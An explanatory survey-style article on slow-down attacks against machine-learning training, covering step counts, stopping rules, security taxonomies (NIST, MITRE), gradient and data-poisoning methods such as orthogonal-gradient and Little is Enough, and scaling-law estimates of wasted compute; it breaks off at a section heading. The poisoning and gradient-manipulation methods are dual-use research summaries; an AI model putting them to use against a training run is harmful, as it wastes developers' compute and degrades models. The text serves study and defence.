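# Slow-down attacks on machine learning training

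## How a training run proceeds and how it can be slowed

A slow-down attack on machine learning is deliberate interference that makes a training run take more time, steps or computing power to reach a given result. A training run is one complete attempt to fit a model, from its starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to its final version. Most research on sabotaged training has studied accuracy-degrading attacks, which aim to make the finished model perform worse. How distinct the two aims are is an open question. Many runs are also slow without any attack, because disks, networks and processors can slow down on their own.

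### The parts of a run

Training proceeds by small, repeated corrections. The program draws a batch, which is a small set of examples from the training data, and computes the model's loss on it, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Finally it moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction. One such update is a step, and the whole procedure goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent. Leaving out an optional penalty term, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, write the update as

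θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · gₜ

Here θ stands for all the weights together, t is the step number, and gₜ is the gradient averaged over the examples in the current batch. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move.

"Stochastic" in stochastic gradient descent refers to the random choice of batches. A batch gradient only estimates the gradient over the whole dataset, and any single estimate can be far off. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) explains that batch gradients average out to the true gradient if every batch is equally likely to come next. Ordinary training code rarely checks that the choice is random.

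An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. In *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model of biological sequences, structures and text, each batch held 1,024 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word fragment or symbol), or about 8.4 million tokens. One epoch over 304.4 billion tokens therefore took about 36,400 steps. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the biggest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, for 450,000 steps with batches of about 34 million tokens, a total of 15.1 trillion tokens.

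Developers track a run by its loss curve, which plots the loss against steps, data or compute. The curve usually drops steeply and then flattens as the loss converges, meaning that it approaches a level at which further training changes it little. In *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, the training loss fell from 11.41 to 2.48. Healthy curves also have spikes. The BioMatrix spikes went away within a few steps, but some runs need intervention. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team that trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, met roughly 20 spikes. Each time, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. That adds up to about 2,000 repeated steps.

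Training can return to an earlier point by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, so a single rollback to the latest copy would lose less than a thousandth of the run. Losing a checkpoint can undo much more work. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that the final checkpoint of an earlier model was lost when the machine holding it shut itself down.

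### Steps multiplied by seconds

Shallue and colleagues split training time into the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Applied to a run with a fixed goal, this gives

time to target = steps to target × seconds per step

An attacker can make training take more steps by making each update less useful, for example by feeding the model its batches in an unhelpful order. The attacker can also make each step take longer, for example by delaying the data or by making one worker in a distributed run keep the others waiting.

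The slow-down factor is the time to target under attack divided by the time to target without an attack. Time to target is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so an attack that causes 20% more steps and makes each step 10% longer has a slow-down factor of 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. A run that would have taken 11.6 days (100,000 steps of 10 seconds each) then takes 15.3 days (120,000 steps of 11 seconds each).

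Interference can slow training by increasing the number of steps it needs, as a toy example shows. Take a model with a single weight θ, a loss of (θ − 3)², a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is 2(θ − 3), so the first step moves the weight from 1 to 1.4 and reduces the loss from 4 to 2.56. After 14 steps, the loss is below 0.01. If the interference halves every gradient, the weight still approaches 3 and the result is still sound, but the loss takes 29 steps to fall below 0.01. If each step takes as long as before, the slow-down factor is about 2.1.

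Training real networks is much more complicated than this. For example, the K2-Horizon and BioMatrix runs used AdamW, a variant of the update rule that rescales each gradient by its own recent size, so merely shrinking the gradients would hardly slow training.

The number of steps and the time per step vary separately in practice. AlgoPerf is a benchmark that times training methods on fixed hardware until the model reaches a set score on validation data, which is held back from training. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) scored 13 entries by time and then by steps. DiLoCo and one version of Muon, which both use computation-heavy updates, did slightly better when scored by steps, since their steps achieve more but take longer. Another comparison kept Muon's settings the same and changed only how the GPUs (the processors doing the training)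 handled a heavy matrix calculation. When every GPU repeated the whole calculation instead of doing a share of it, the benchmark score dropped from 0.42 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 means fastest on every task. Both versions used the same update rule, so the drop probably came almost entirely from slower steps.

Hardware changes in the middle of a run are similar. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes moving a language model's production run from 32 machines to 16 about halfway through, while keeping the batch size fixed. Such a move doesn't change the planned number of steps, so any delay it causes shows up only in elapsed time, not on a plot of loss against steps.

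Batch size also links the two factors. In every combination of model, data and training method that Shallue and colleagues tried, increasing the batch size at first reduced the required steps in proportion, then brought diminishing returns, and finally made no difference. A fault or an attacker that silently drops half the examples from every batch could therefore roughly double the steps needed in one run and barely change the number in another.

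A slow-down factor also means little without a stated target. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the AlgoPerf targets 10% easier, their baseline method reached the target for predicting clicks on advertisements in about 5% of the original time, but still took about 75% of the original time to reach the language-modelling target. An attack that slows training only late in a run might therefore have a factor close to 1 for an easy target and a very large one for a hard target. If the run never reaches the target, the factor has no finite value.

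### What ends the run

Whether a slow-down costs the victim time or quality depends largely on the rule for stopping.

Under a target rule, the developer trains until the model reaches a fixed accuracy or loss. A slow-down then makes the run longer but leaves the model about as good as it would have been. In the toy case, the developer trains for 29 steps instead of 14.

With early stopping, the developer halts the run when progress ceases, usually after the validation loss has failed to improve by some minimum amount. Suppose the toy run ends as soon as one step lowers the loss by less than 0.005. The undisturbed run stops after 14 steps with a loss of 0.008. With halved gradients it stops after 25, so the victim runs 11 extra steps and still ends up with a higher loss, 0.021. A much stronger slow-down shortens the run. If the gradients shrink to a thousandth of their size, the run ends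 after the first step, because that step lowers the loss by less than 0.005, which the rule treats as no progress.

The third possibility is a fixed compute budget. The K2 Team decided in advance to train its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. A slow-down that raised the number of steps needed to reach a target would have left that total unchanged and produced a worse model. In the toy case, a budget of 14 steps gives a loss of 0.21 with halved gradients and 0.008 without interference. Such budgets often run out before convergence. Manacá-1B's validation loss was still falling when its schedule ended, and Shallue and colleagues observed in 2018 that for many important problems the best models are still improving when training stops, because waiting longer is impractical.

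Longer steps don't harm the model if the developer has committed to training it on a fixed number of tokens, but they do if the developer has rented the machines for a fixed number of days, because the model then trains on fewer tokens.

| Rule that ends the run | Model needs more steps | Each step takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy or loss | Longer run, similar model | Longer run, same model |
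| Early stopping | Longer run, or an early end and a worse model | Longer run, same model |
| Fixed number of steps or tokens | Same length, worse model | Longer run, same model |
| Fixed hours or money | Same length, worse model | Fewer steps completed, worse model |

A victim with money left can try to train past the planned end, so that the model is late rather than worse. How easily this works depends on the learning rate schedule. The Manacá-1B developers used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a curve timed to finish with the run, in their case at a tenth of its peak. Extra steps at that point change the weights only a little, so a proper extension needs a new schedule. The Agaram developers instead held the rate constant for 43.5 billion tokens and lowered it only over the last 6.5 billion. A short final decay can start from any checkpoint in the constant stage,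 so a developer who sees the loss falling too slowly can just extend that stage.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by which of three properties they damage, all of which are defined in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see information, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Copying a model's weights during training breaches confidentiality, and planting a hidden behaviour in the model breaches integrity. A slow-down looks most like a breach of availability, because the developer gets the model late.

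Slow-down attacks on training fit the availability category less closely than they seem to. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on AI under nearly the same three headings, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It describes availability attacks as disrupting access to a system's services, with effects that typically appear once the system is in use, but a slowed training run causes harm before there is any service to disrupt. Shumailov and colleagues, in their work on data order, avoid this problem by defining availability as the time and effort needed to train a model. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to cover a model's usefulness as well.

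*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced "sponge" inputs, which make a finished model use more time or energy to produce an answer. One 50-character text increased the response time of Microsoft Azure's translator from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. An attack on training instead increases the time or energy needed to produce the model. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 attacks, only one of which has that aim.

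## The view that slowing training is a separate kind of attack

Some researchers treat slow-downs as a separate kind of attack because they can harm the developer without harming the model. In the toy run with halved gradients, the weight still settles at 3, but the developer pays for 29 steps instead of 14. In such cases the developer loses time and money, and tests of the finished model show nothing wrong.

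As Shumailov and colleagues define it, an availability attack can slow a run "without disrupting the overall learning procedure". They concede that availability "can also mean a model's ability to reach original accuracy", but they count damage to that ability as a breach of integrity. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, make the same distinction with different terms. They call an attack that leaves the model unusable an availability attack, and an attempt to stall learning a "slow down attack". They argue that slow-downs matter because large models are so expensive to train.

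The argument for a separate category is that slow-down attacks differ from accuracy-degrading attacks in the attacker's goal, the victim's loss, how the attack can be detected and how the damage can be repaired.

### What the attacker wants

If delay is a goal of its own, it should call for a different attack. On paper it does. Bouaziz and colleagues start from gradient attacks, in which someone who controls part of a distributed run sends in false gradients. Write g for the honest gradient and g′ for the average of the honest and false gradients together. A small step then changes the loss by about

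change in loss ≈ −η (g · g′)

The product g · g′ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, as they do in an ordinary step, and the loss falls. In the gradient ascent attack, the attacker tries to ruin the model by making g′ point the opposite way, so that every step raises the loss. An attacker who only wants to stall the run can use the orthogonal gradient attack, which makes g′ perpendicular to g. The product is then zero, and the weights move without the model getting better. Bouaziz and colleagues also test an older method, Little is Enough, which shifts each component of the honest gradient by a chosen multiple of its usual spread so that the false gradients can pass for honest ones.

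At full strength, a slow-down attack can keep training from making any progress, which leaves a model as useless as one that the attacker has wrecked. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With only 1% false gradients and no defence, all three methods held validation accuracy at about 10%, the score of random guessing.

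Delay is therefore a distinct goal only for an attacker who deliberately does less damage than they could. Such an attacker has a reason to limit the damage: a developer will probably cancel a run that is making no progress, and a cancelled run wastes no more money.

### What the victim loses

The victim of a pure slow-down attack loses time and money, while an accuracy-degrading attack lowers the quality of the model. This distinction holds only if the developer trains until the model reaches a fixed target.

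Wasted money doesn't distinguish slow-down attacks from other attacks either. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has an entry called "Erode AI Model Integrity" for adversarial inputs that degrade a model's performance. One consequence it lists is the victim "wasting time and money" on trying to fix the system and on doing the system's work by hand.

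A developer whose run has only been slowed can pay for more training steps and get the planned model, whereas paying for a second run on corrupted data would produce another bad model. This difference depends largely on whether more training really does repair a slowed run.

### What gives the attack away

According to NIST, developers can usually detect attacks that degrade a whole model because these attacks cause a large drop in standard performance metrics, such as accuracy and precision. Monitoring these metrics won't detect an attack that slows training without changing the model's final accuracy.

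Bouaziz and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of how often that happens. They asked whether an attacker who can't send false gradients could get the same effect by submitting training images, which is a form of data poisoning. At each step, their attacker uses a separate set of similar images to calculate a harmful gradient. The attacker then adjusts some poison images until the gradient they produce resembles the harmful one, keeps their pixel values within the valid range and adds them to the batch. The match is imperfect because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the gradient has one component for every model weight.

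The result depended on the victim's update rule. With plain stochastic gradient descent, three of four runs diverged and accuracy collapsed when Little is Enough images made up 1% of each batch. With Adam, on which AdamW is based, none of the attacks reduced the model's accuracy to chance, because Adam rescales the gradients and training can't diverge as abruptly. The attacks still slowed training. The table gives the epoch at which the model reached its best validation accuracy under Adam, with that accuracy in brackets.

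| Poison in each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) |
| 1% | 5 (66.4%) | 5 (66.4%) | 6 (66.3%) |
| 5% | 7 (66.5%) | 7 (65.3%) | 7 (66.3%) |
| 10% | 19 (63.6%) | 14 (63.9%) | 10 (65.7%) |
| 20% | 34 (61.2%) | 17 (62.5%) | 22 (62.1%) |

With 5% gradient ascent poison, the best epoch moved from 4 to 7, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A developer who looked only at the final score might well miss that. For a target accuracy of 66.5%, the slow-down factor would be at least about 1.75, since the clean run had passed that level by epoch 4. With 20% poison, the best epoch moved to 34, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points, which a developer would be much more likely to notice.

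So in this experiment, only mild delays could occur with a normal-looking score. The epoch of best accuracy is a rough measure of speed, though, because a curve that has flattened out can peak almost anywhere. The attacker was also unrealistically strong, since it could read the model's current weights and insert fresh images at every step. Bouaziz and colleagues call the set-up impractical for now.

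At 10% and 20% poison, gradient ascent delayed the best epoch more than the orthogonal gradient attack, which was designed to stall training. An attacker's goal may therefore be hard to infer from the attack's effect on the training run, even when it is clear from the formula.

### What repairs the damage

The Adam runs don't support the view that a slow-down only delays learning, in which case more computing power should make up for it. Bouaziz and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, so the run that peaked at epoch 34 had 16 more epochs to improve but didn't. Even with 1% poison, about 45 further epochs did not recover the last 0.7 points.

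However, the poisoning continued until the end of those runs. A fairer test would stop the interference and let training continue, as in Shumailov and colleagues' data-ordering experiments, where the attacker interferes for a single epoch. The claim that compute is enough is most plausible for attacks that end before training does, or that only slow each step.

An attack built purely to reduce accuracy shows the contrast. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, let an attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images before the run starts. The attacker chooses the replacements to

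maximise E[ loss(x; θ(X′)) ]

where X′ is the altered dataset, θ(X′) stands for the weights that training on it produces, and E is the average over new images x. Only the finished model enters this formula. The number of steps appears nowhere in it.

Engstrom and colleagues compute a metagradient to find the best replacements. An ordinary gradient gives the effect of each weight on the loss, while their metagradient gives the effect of each pixel in the poison images on the finished model's loss, traced back through every step of training. They nudge the pixels in the harmful direction, train a new model from scratch and repeat.

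Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data. Engstrom and colleagues had modified the training procedure to make metagradients useful, so they also tested the poison on a standard procedure, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

Restarting training doesn't help the victim, because the poison still worked when each round of the attack used fresh starting weights and newly shuffled data. For such attacks, NIST lists removing the poisoned examples or changing the training method so that they count for less (for instance, by letting several models vote), but it doesn't list training for longer.

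Engstrom and colleagues also report that this kind of damage is hard to do. Standard training seems quite robust to malicious data, and earlier attackers struggled to reduce a deep model's accuracy by more than the share of data they had corrupted. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, the strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. This gives some support to studying delay separately. Bouaziz and colleagues' images failed to ruin the models trained with Adam, but the best epoch in the 5% runs moved from 4 to 7. A researcher who measured only final accuracy would have recorded those runs as failed attacks.

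### How "availability" came to mean accuracy

The two meanings of availability go back to early work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. In this line of work, an attacker violates integrity by getting something harmful past the filter, and violates availability by causing a denial of service in which the filter blocks harmless items.

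That use of the word is close to literal for a spam filter, because a filter that blocks legitimate mail takes away the user's access to it. A later journal article by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues applied the taxonomy to SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. NIST describes one such attack, in which the attacker sent spam containing long sequences of words from ordinary emails, and the filter learned to treat ordinary emails as spam.

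The term then spread to any attack that degrades a whole model. NIST describes the early attacks as degrading a model's performance across the board so as to "effectively prevent its use". The term has much less to do with access when the target is an image classifier, which still returns a result for every request on time. "Unavailable" then means only that the results are too poor to rely on.

The older security meaning is still used alongside this one. In a 2025 presentation, Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, said that an availability attack disrupts "timely and reliable access" to the model, while an integrity attack causes incorrect output. Taken literally, these definitions would make a general loss of accuracy an integrity violation, as it is for Shumailov and colleagues, and "availability" could then refer to delay.

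### Where a slowed run falls in current taxonomies

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, classes deliberate interference with "timely and reliable access" to a predictive AI system's services as an "availability breakdown". NIST says such an attack can begin during training, so a slow-down can fit this general category if a late model counts as a lack of timely access.

Slowing training fits badly under the narrower headings. NIST describes availability poisoning as typically degrading the model on all inputs. Energy-latency attacks concern time and energy, but the attacker carries them out by querying a finished model. NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms that AI runs on to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An attacker who poisons the data so that training takes more steps is therefore within NIST's scope, while one who makes each step longer by tampering with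 the computer network probably isn't, even though the developer may wait equally long.

Slow-down attacks partly match several entries in MITRE's catalogue. The broadest relevant category, "Impact", includes techniques that "disrupt availability or compromise integrity", which is broad enough to include a slow-down. "Cost Harvesting" comes closest to the motive, since the attacker overloads a victim's AI service "with the intent of increasing the cost", but the methods described are queries and prompts to a running service. "Training Data Poisoning" matches one possible method, but the effects listed are errors, bias, backdoors and degraded performance in the resulting model. Reordering the data fits that entry less well, because the manipulations it covers are mostly changes to samples, labels and feedback.

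Another MITRE entry, "Modify AI Model Architecture", mentions adding faulty operations "to increase computation costs". If an attacker did this before training, every step would take longer. MITRE therefore describes at least one technique that could slow a run, though it doesn't present the technique as an attack on training time.

| Source | General loss of accuracy | Slower training |
|---|---|---|
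| Shumailov and colleagues | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Availability attack, if the model becomes unusable | Slow-down attack |
| NIST | Availability poisoning | Possibly an availability breakdown, with no subclass that fits |
| MITRE | Erode AI Model Integrity, Training Data Poisoning and others | Partial matches under several techniques |

The labels matter because defenders work from lists like these. A defender who followed NIST's advice on availability poisoning would clean the training data and test the finished model's accuracy. Neither check would show whether training took longer than it should have to reach its target.

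### How little research there is

NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024, but very few concern the speed of training. Even the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues of energy-latency attacks, which make AI systems slow or expensive, deals almost entirely with finished models. Of the 25 works in its main table, 19 describe attacks on a model already in use. The other six interfere with training, but five of them aim to make the finished model run slower or use more power, for example by preventing it from taking shortcuts on easy inputs.

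The exception is a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues on attacking image classifiers during training. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues mark it with a special symbol and note that its "distinct objective" is to increase training time and cost.

The count of one paper in 25 is probably too low. The table omits Shumailov and colleagues' work on data order, which appeared four years before the survey. Other results are hard to find because they appear in papers about something else. Bouaziz and colleagues, for example, measured delay in a study mainly about whether poisoned data could make a model useless.

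The shortage of papers is weak evidence that slow-downs are a separate category of attack. Researchers may have overlooked them because standard taxonomies have no obvious place for them. They may also have seen little reason to study delay separately from accuracy, since an attacker who can slow a run substantially often damages the model too.

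## The view that a slowed run is only a worse model

A sceptic can accept that interference slows learning but deny that slow-downs need their own category. Developers of large models usually fix the budget before training, and under a fixed budget slower learning means a higher final loss. On this view, a slow-down is just an accuracy-degrading attack, and the tests and defences for such attacks already cover it.

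The way researchers measure attacks fits this view. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg wrote in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that most work on attacking distributed training dealt with "convergence prevention", where the attacker tries to keep the model from reaching good accuracy. They scored their own version by the best accuracy the model reached in a fixed number of epochs (400 for CIFAR-10). On that measure, a model that only needed more time looks the same as one with lasting damage. Some newer work separates delay from lasting damage. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues list "convergence sabotage" as an attack on availability and backdoors as attacks on integrity.

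The sceptic's argument applies only when the model learns less from its budget, so it doesn't cover an attack that only makes each step take longer in a run with a fixed number of steps.

### Converting delay into loss

Scaling laws show how far delay and damage are interchangeable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the compute spent on it. A common form is

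L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

where C is the compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible part of the loss, which shrinks as compute grows. The exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks, and A sets its overall size.

Now suppose an attack has a slow-down factor of s. A run that spends C gets only as far as an undisturbed run would get with C/s, so its loss is

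L(C/s) = E + s^a · A · C^(−a)

The floor stays the same and the reducible part grows by a factor of s^a. With a = 0.05 and s = 1.3, the factor is 1.3^0.05 = 1.013, a rise of about 1.3%. Conversely, a 1% rise in the reducible part implies s = 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20 = 1.22, so offsetting it takes about 22% more compute. With a = 0.15, the same slow-down raises the reducible part by about 4.0%, and offsetting a 1% rise takes about 7% more compute. Both exponents are illustrative, though each is close to published values.

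These figures apply if the interference continues during the extra training. If it stops at the planned end of the run, a model slowed by a factor of 1.3 has done 77% (1/1.3) of the planned learning, and the extra training has to cover only the remaining 23%.

Researchers who compare training methods already use this conversion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) rates a method by its "compute multiplier", the compute a standard method needs to reach some loss divided by the compute the new method needs. The paper's method, ADANA, scored up to 1.4 against AdamW. An attack that slowed ADANA by a factor of 1.4 would leave the victim about where AdamW would have got without the attack. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies the same idea to training steps by fitting a curve to a baseline run and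 reading off the step at which the baseline reached a given loss.

### Which exponent to use

Ferbach and colleagues also collected exponents from other work. Nearly all the studies that fitted a curve without a floor found an exponent of about 0.05. Fits with a floor mostly gave larger values. The exponent was 0.154 for Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data, and 0.120 for points that Ferbach and colleagues read off a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Their own runs gave 0.065 to 0.074, depending on how they counted compute. An exponent of 0.05 therefore describes the total loss, while 0.15 describes only the part above the floor.

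The choice of floor can change the exponent a great deal while barely changing the predicted effect of a slow-down on loss. On one set of AdamW runs, Ferbach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.048 when they held the floor close to zero and 0.074 when they let it rise to about 1.05. At 100 petaflop-hours of compute, which is within the range of those runs, a slow-down factor of 1.3 raises the total loss by 1.3% under the first fit and 1.2% under the second. Converting a slow-down into a loss increase gives the wrong result if the exponent comes from one fit and the floor from another.

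There is also a theoretical case for a value near 0.15. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of today's language models fix the exponent at 1/6, and they found good agreement with two model families, Chinchilla and Farseer. That figure assumes a developer who picks the best model size for the budget, whereas a slow-down happens after the developer has chosen the size. Under Liu and Gore's formula, using 1/6 anyway is accurate enough here. At the best allocation, half of the reducible loss comes from limited model size and half from limited training, and the training half shrinks with an exponent of 1/3. A slow-down factor of 1.3 raises that half by 9.1% and so the whole reducible loss by 4.6%, compared with 4.5% from the simpler calculation with 1/6.

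Small models can give much steeper curves. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent of 0.317 from six models with 34 million to 344 million weights.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Rise in reducible loss when s = 1.3 | Extra compute to make good a 1% rise in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Typical fit without a floor, so all loss counts as reducible | 1.3% | 22% |
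| 0.074 | Ferbach and colleagues, own runs | 2.0% | 14% |
| 0.15 | Close to the Chinchilla value | 4.0% | 7% |
| 1/6 | Liu and Gore | 4.5% | 6% |
| 0.317 | Chudnovsky and colleagues, small models | 8.7% | 3% |

### How much waste a small gap can hide

The conversion supports much of the sceptic's view. Under a fixed budget, a delay makes the finished model worse by an amount that depends on the size of the delay. But the effect is small, and it looks even smaller to a developer who watches the total loss, as most do.

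A model with a planned final loss of 2.00, an exponent of 0.15 and the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 has only 0.31 of reducible loss. A slow-down factor of 1.3 raises the reducible part by 4.0%, or about 0.012, which is 0.6% of the total loss. A final loss of 2.02 would be only 1% above plan, but the extra 0.02 is 6.5% of the reducible part, which corresponds to a slow-down factor of 1.52. A developer who ignored that 1% would have wasted about a third of the budget.

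Chudnovsky and colleagues measured waste on this scale without any attacker. They studied repeated documents, which are hard to remove completely from training data. Nine-tenths of each model's training tokens came from documents used once, and the other tenth came from a smaller pool repeated many times. They held total compute fixed and changed only how concentrated the repetition was. Repeating a medium-sized pool a moderate number of times did more harm than repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool thousands of times. For the largest model, the damage was worst at somewhere between 100 and 155 repeats.

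Across all their settings, the worst repetition raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. For models trained on the standard 20 tokens per weight, Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated that the worst cases wasted between 19% and 33% of the compute, a slow-down factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. They conclude that looking only at loss "systematically understates the practical cost". The 33% figure also shows that the repeated text harmed the largest model's training, because if a tenth of the tokens had simply taught it nothing, it would have lost only about a tenth of its compute.

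These estimates are less exact than they look, because the fitted curve is based on six points and a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the compute estimate by about 3%. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the peak as the firm result and the percentages as point estimates.

A gap of 1% is well above the random variation between runs. According to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), runs with identical settings differ by about 0.1% in final loss. In the example with a planned loss of 2.00, a 0.1% gap corresponds to about 4% more compute. A developer with an undisturbed copy of the run could therefore clearly see a slow-down factor of 1.3. But nobody is likely to pay for a second copy of a very large run just for comparison.

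Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A gap of 0.02 on that sample therefore equalled about 11 months of progress in the earlier period and about seven weeks in the later one. Both better methods and bigger budgets drove that progress, so the figures don't translate directly into compute. They do suggest that a frontier developer should care about loss differences in the second decimal place.

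The sceptic also needs a measure that covers all of training, and pretraining loss covers only the first stage. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Interference with the reinforcement learning would therefore not change the pretraining loss. A developer could still look for lower task scores, but would need a separate curve to convert them into lost compute.

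### Recoverable delay and permanent loss

Converting the final loss into a slow-down factor assumes that the damage is recoverable, meaning that more training would bring the model to the loss it would have reached without the attack. Damage is permanent if no amount of further training on that run would do this. A single measurement of the final loss can't show which kind of damage occurred, and the formula gives a slow-down factor in both cases.

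Unlike a constant slow-down, a permanent plateau produces an apparent slow-down factor that keeps growing with compute. Suppose interference raises the floor in the example from 1.69 to 1.70 and has no other effect. The run ends at 2.01 instead of 2.00, which the formula converts into a slow-down factor of 1.24. If the developer trains with ten times the compute, the apparent factor is 1.35. The developer can still reach 2.00 by using about 24% more compute, but no amount of compute will reach 1.695, which is below the new floor. The most heavily poisoned Adam runs of Bouaziz and colleagues look more like a plateau than a delay.

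Resets also make the conversion unreliable, because each one erases a fixed amount of work rather than a fixed proportion. If an attacker erases all progress at epoch 10 of a 100-epoch run, the model ends up where it would have been at epoch 90, a slow-down factor of 1.11. The same reset at epoch 90 leaves only ten epochs of learning, and the factor is 10. With an exponent of 0.15, that would raise the reducible loss by 41%. A factor measured for an early reset therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of a late one. In either case, a developer with a good checkpoint could recover most of the erased progress.

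Real resets may also do some lasting harm. Shumailov and colleagues interfered with the order of the data only at epoch 10. In one case, where they ordered the batches from low loss to high, the model's accuracy was still 3% lower at epoch 100. If the attack had only erased the first ten epochs, the model at epoch 100 should have matched an undisturbed one at about epoch 90, and the last ten epochs of a long run rarely add that much accuracy. Either some of the damage was permanent, or the attack left the weights at a worse starting point than fresh ones.

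A recoverable delay can also take many more steps to make up once the learning rate schedule has ended. In Liu and Gore's account, the loss depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, not on the number of steps. Under a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, like Manacá-1B's, the average rate is about 55% of the peak, so each further step at the final rate counts for less than a fifth of an average one. After a slow-down factor of 1.3, making up the missing 23% at that rate would take about 1.3 times as many steps as the whole original run. If the schedule ended at zero, further steps at the final rate would do nothing. Extending the run under a new schedule avoids this problem, but the scaling law for the original run doesn't predict how much more training that would take.

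### Whether stalling is worth the attacker's trouble

Baruch and colleagues had a more practical reason for not taking stalled training very seriously. They called convergence prevention "not very interesting" because it brings the attacker no lasting advantage. With a backdoor, by contrast, the model still gives the attacker's chosen answer after training ends, whenever the trigger appears. They added that the victim of a stalled run knows something is wrong and will probably respond, for instance by blocking groups of workers in turn and watching what changes.

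A strong attack can reduce accuracy so much that any developer who had trained such a model before would notice. "A Little Is Enough" tested an attack that corrupted a fifth of the workers and shifted each of those workers' values by one standard deviation. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28% from its normal level of 59.6% when the server averaged everyone's contribution, and by 66% when the server used Krum, a defence that keeps only the contribution closest to its neighbours.

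The objection is much weaker against partial slowing. An attacker who wants to slow training by a factor of 1.3 needs to change the final loss by only about 1%, and the victim gets a model that works. Blocking workers one at a time would also be less informative, since the victim would have to detect a small change in speed rather than a sudden recovery.

Baruch and colleagues also found that their backdoor attack lowered ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy as a side effect, from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6% depending on the defence. They judged even this drop "probably unsuspicious" to someone training for a new task who didn't know what accuracy to expect.

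Some developers, however, know what loss to expect. Ferbach and colleagues note that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. With a forecast that precise, a 1% gap might well prompt an investigation, but the developer would still have to work out whether an attack, a fault or a poor choice of settings caused it. Partial slowing is more likely to escape notice in a run with a new kind of data or model, for which nobody has a reliable forecast.

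Baruch and colleagues are right that slowing a training run gives no future benefit to an attacker who wants control over the finished model, but a rival who wants to release first may need only the delay.

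## The view that slow training is an ordinary fault

A training run can be slow for many innocent reasons, which a developer should rule out before blaming a rival. Processors overheat, networks get congested and programmers divide work unevenly. Engineers call it a fail-slow fault when a component keeps working but too slowly, and they call a worker a straggler when it finishes its share of a step late and makes the others wait. On the third view of slow-downs, such ordinary faults account for nearly all lost training time, so developers should find and fix slow components without asking whether anyone slowed them on purpose.

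The evidence for this view is mostly about the time per step, not the number of steps.

### Why one late worker delays thousands

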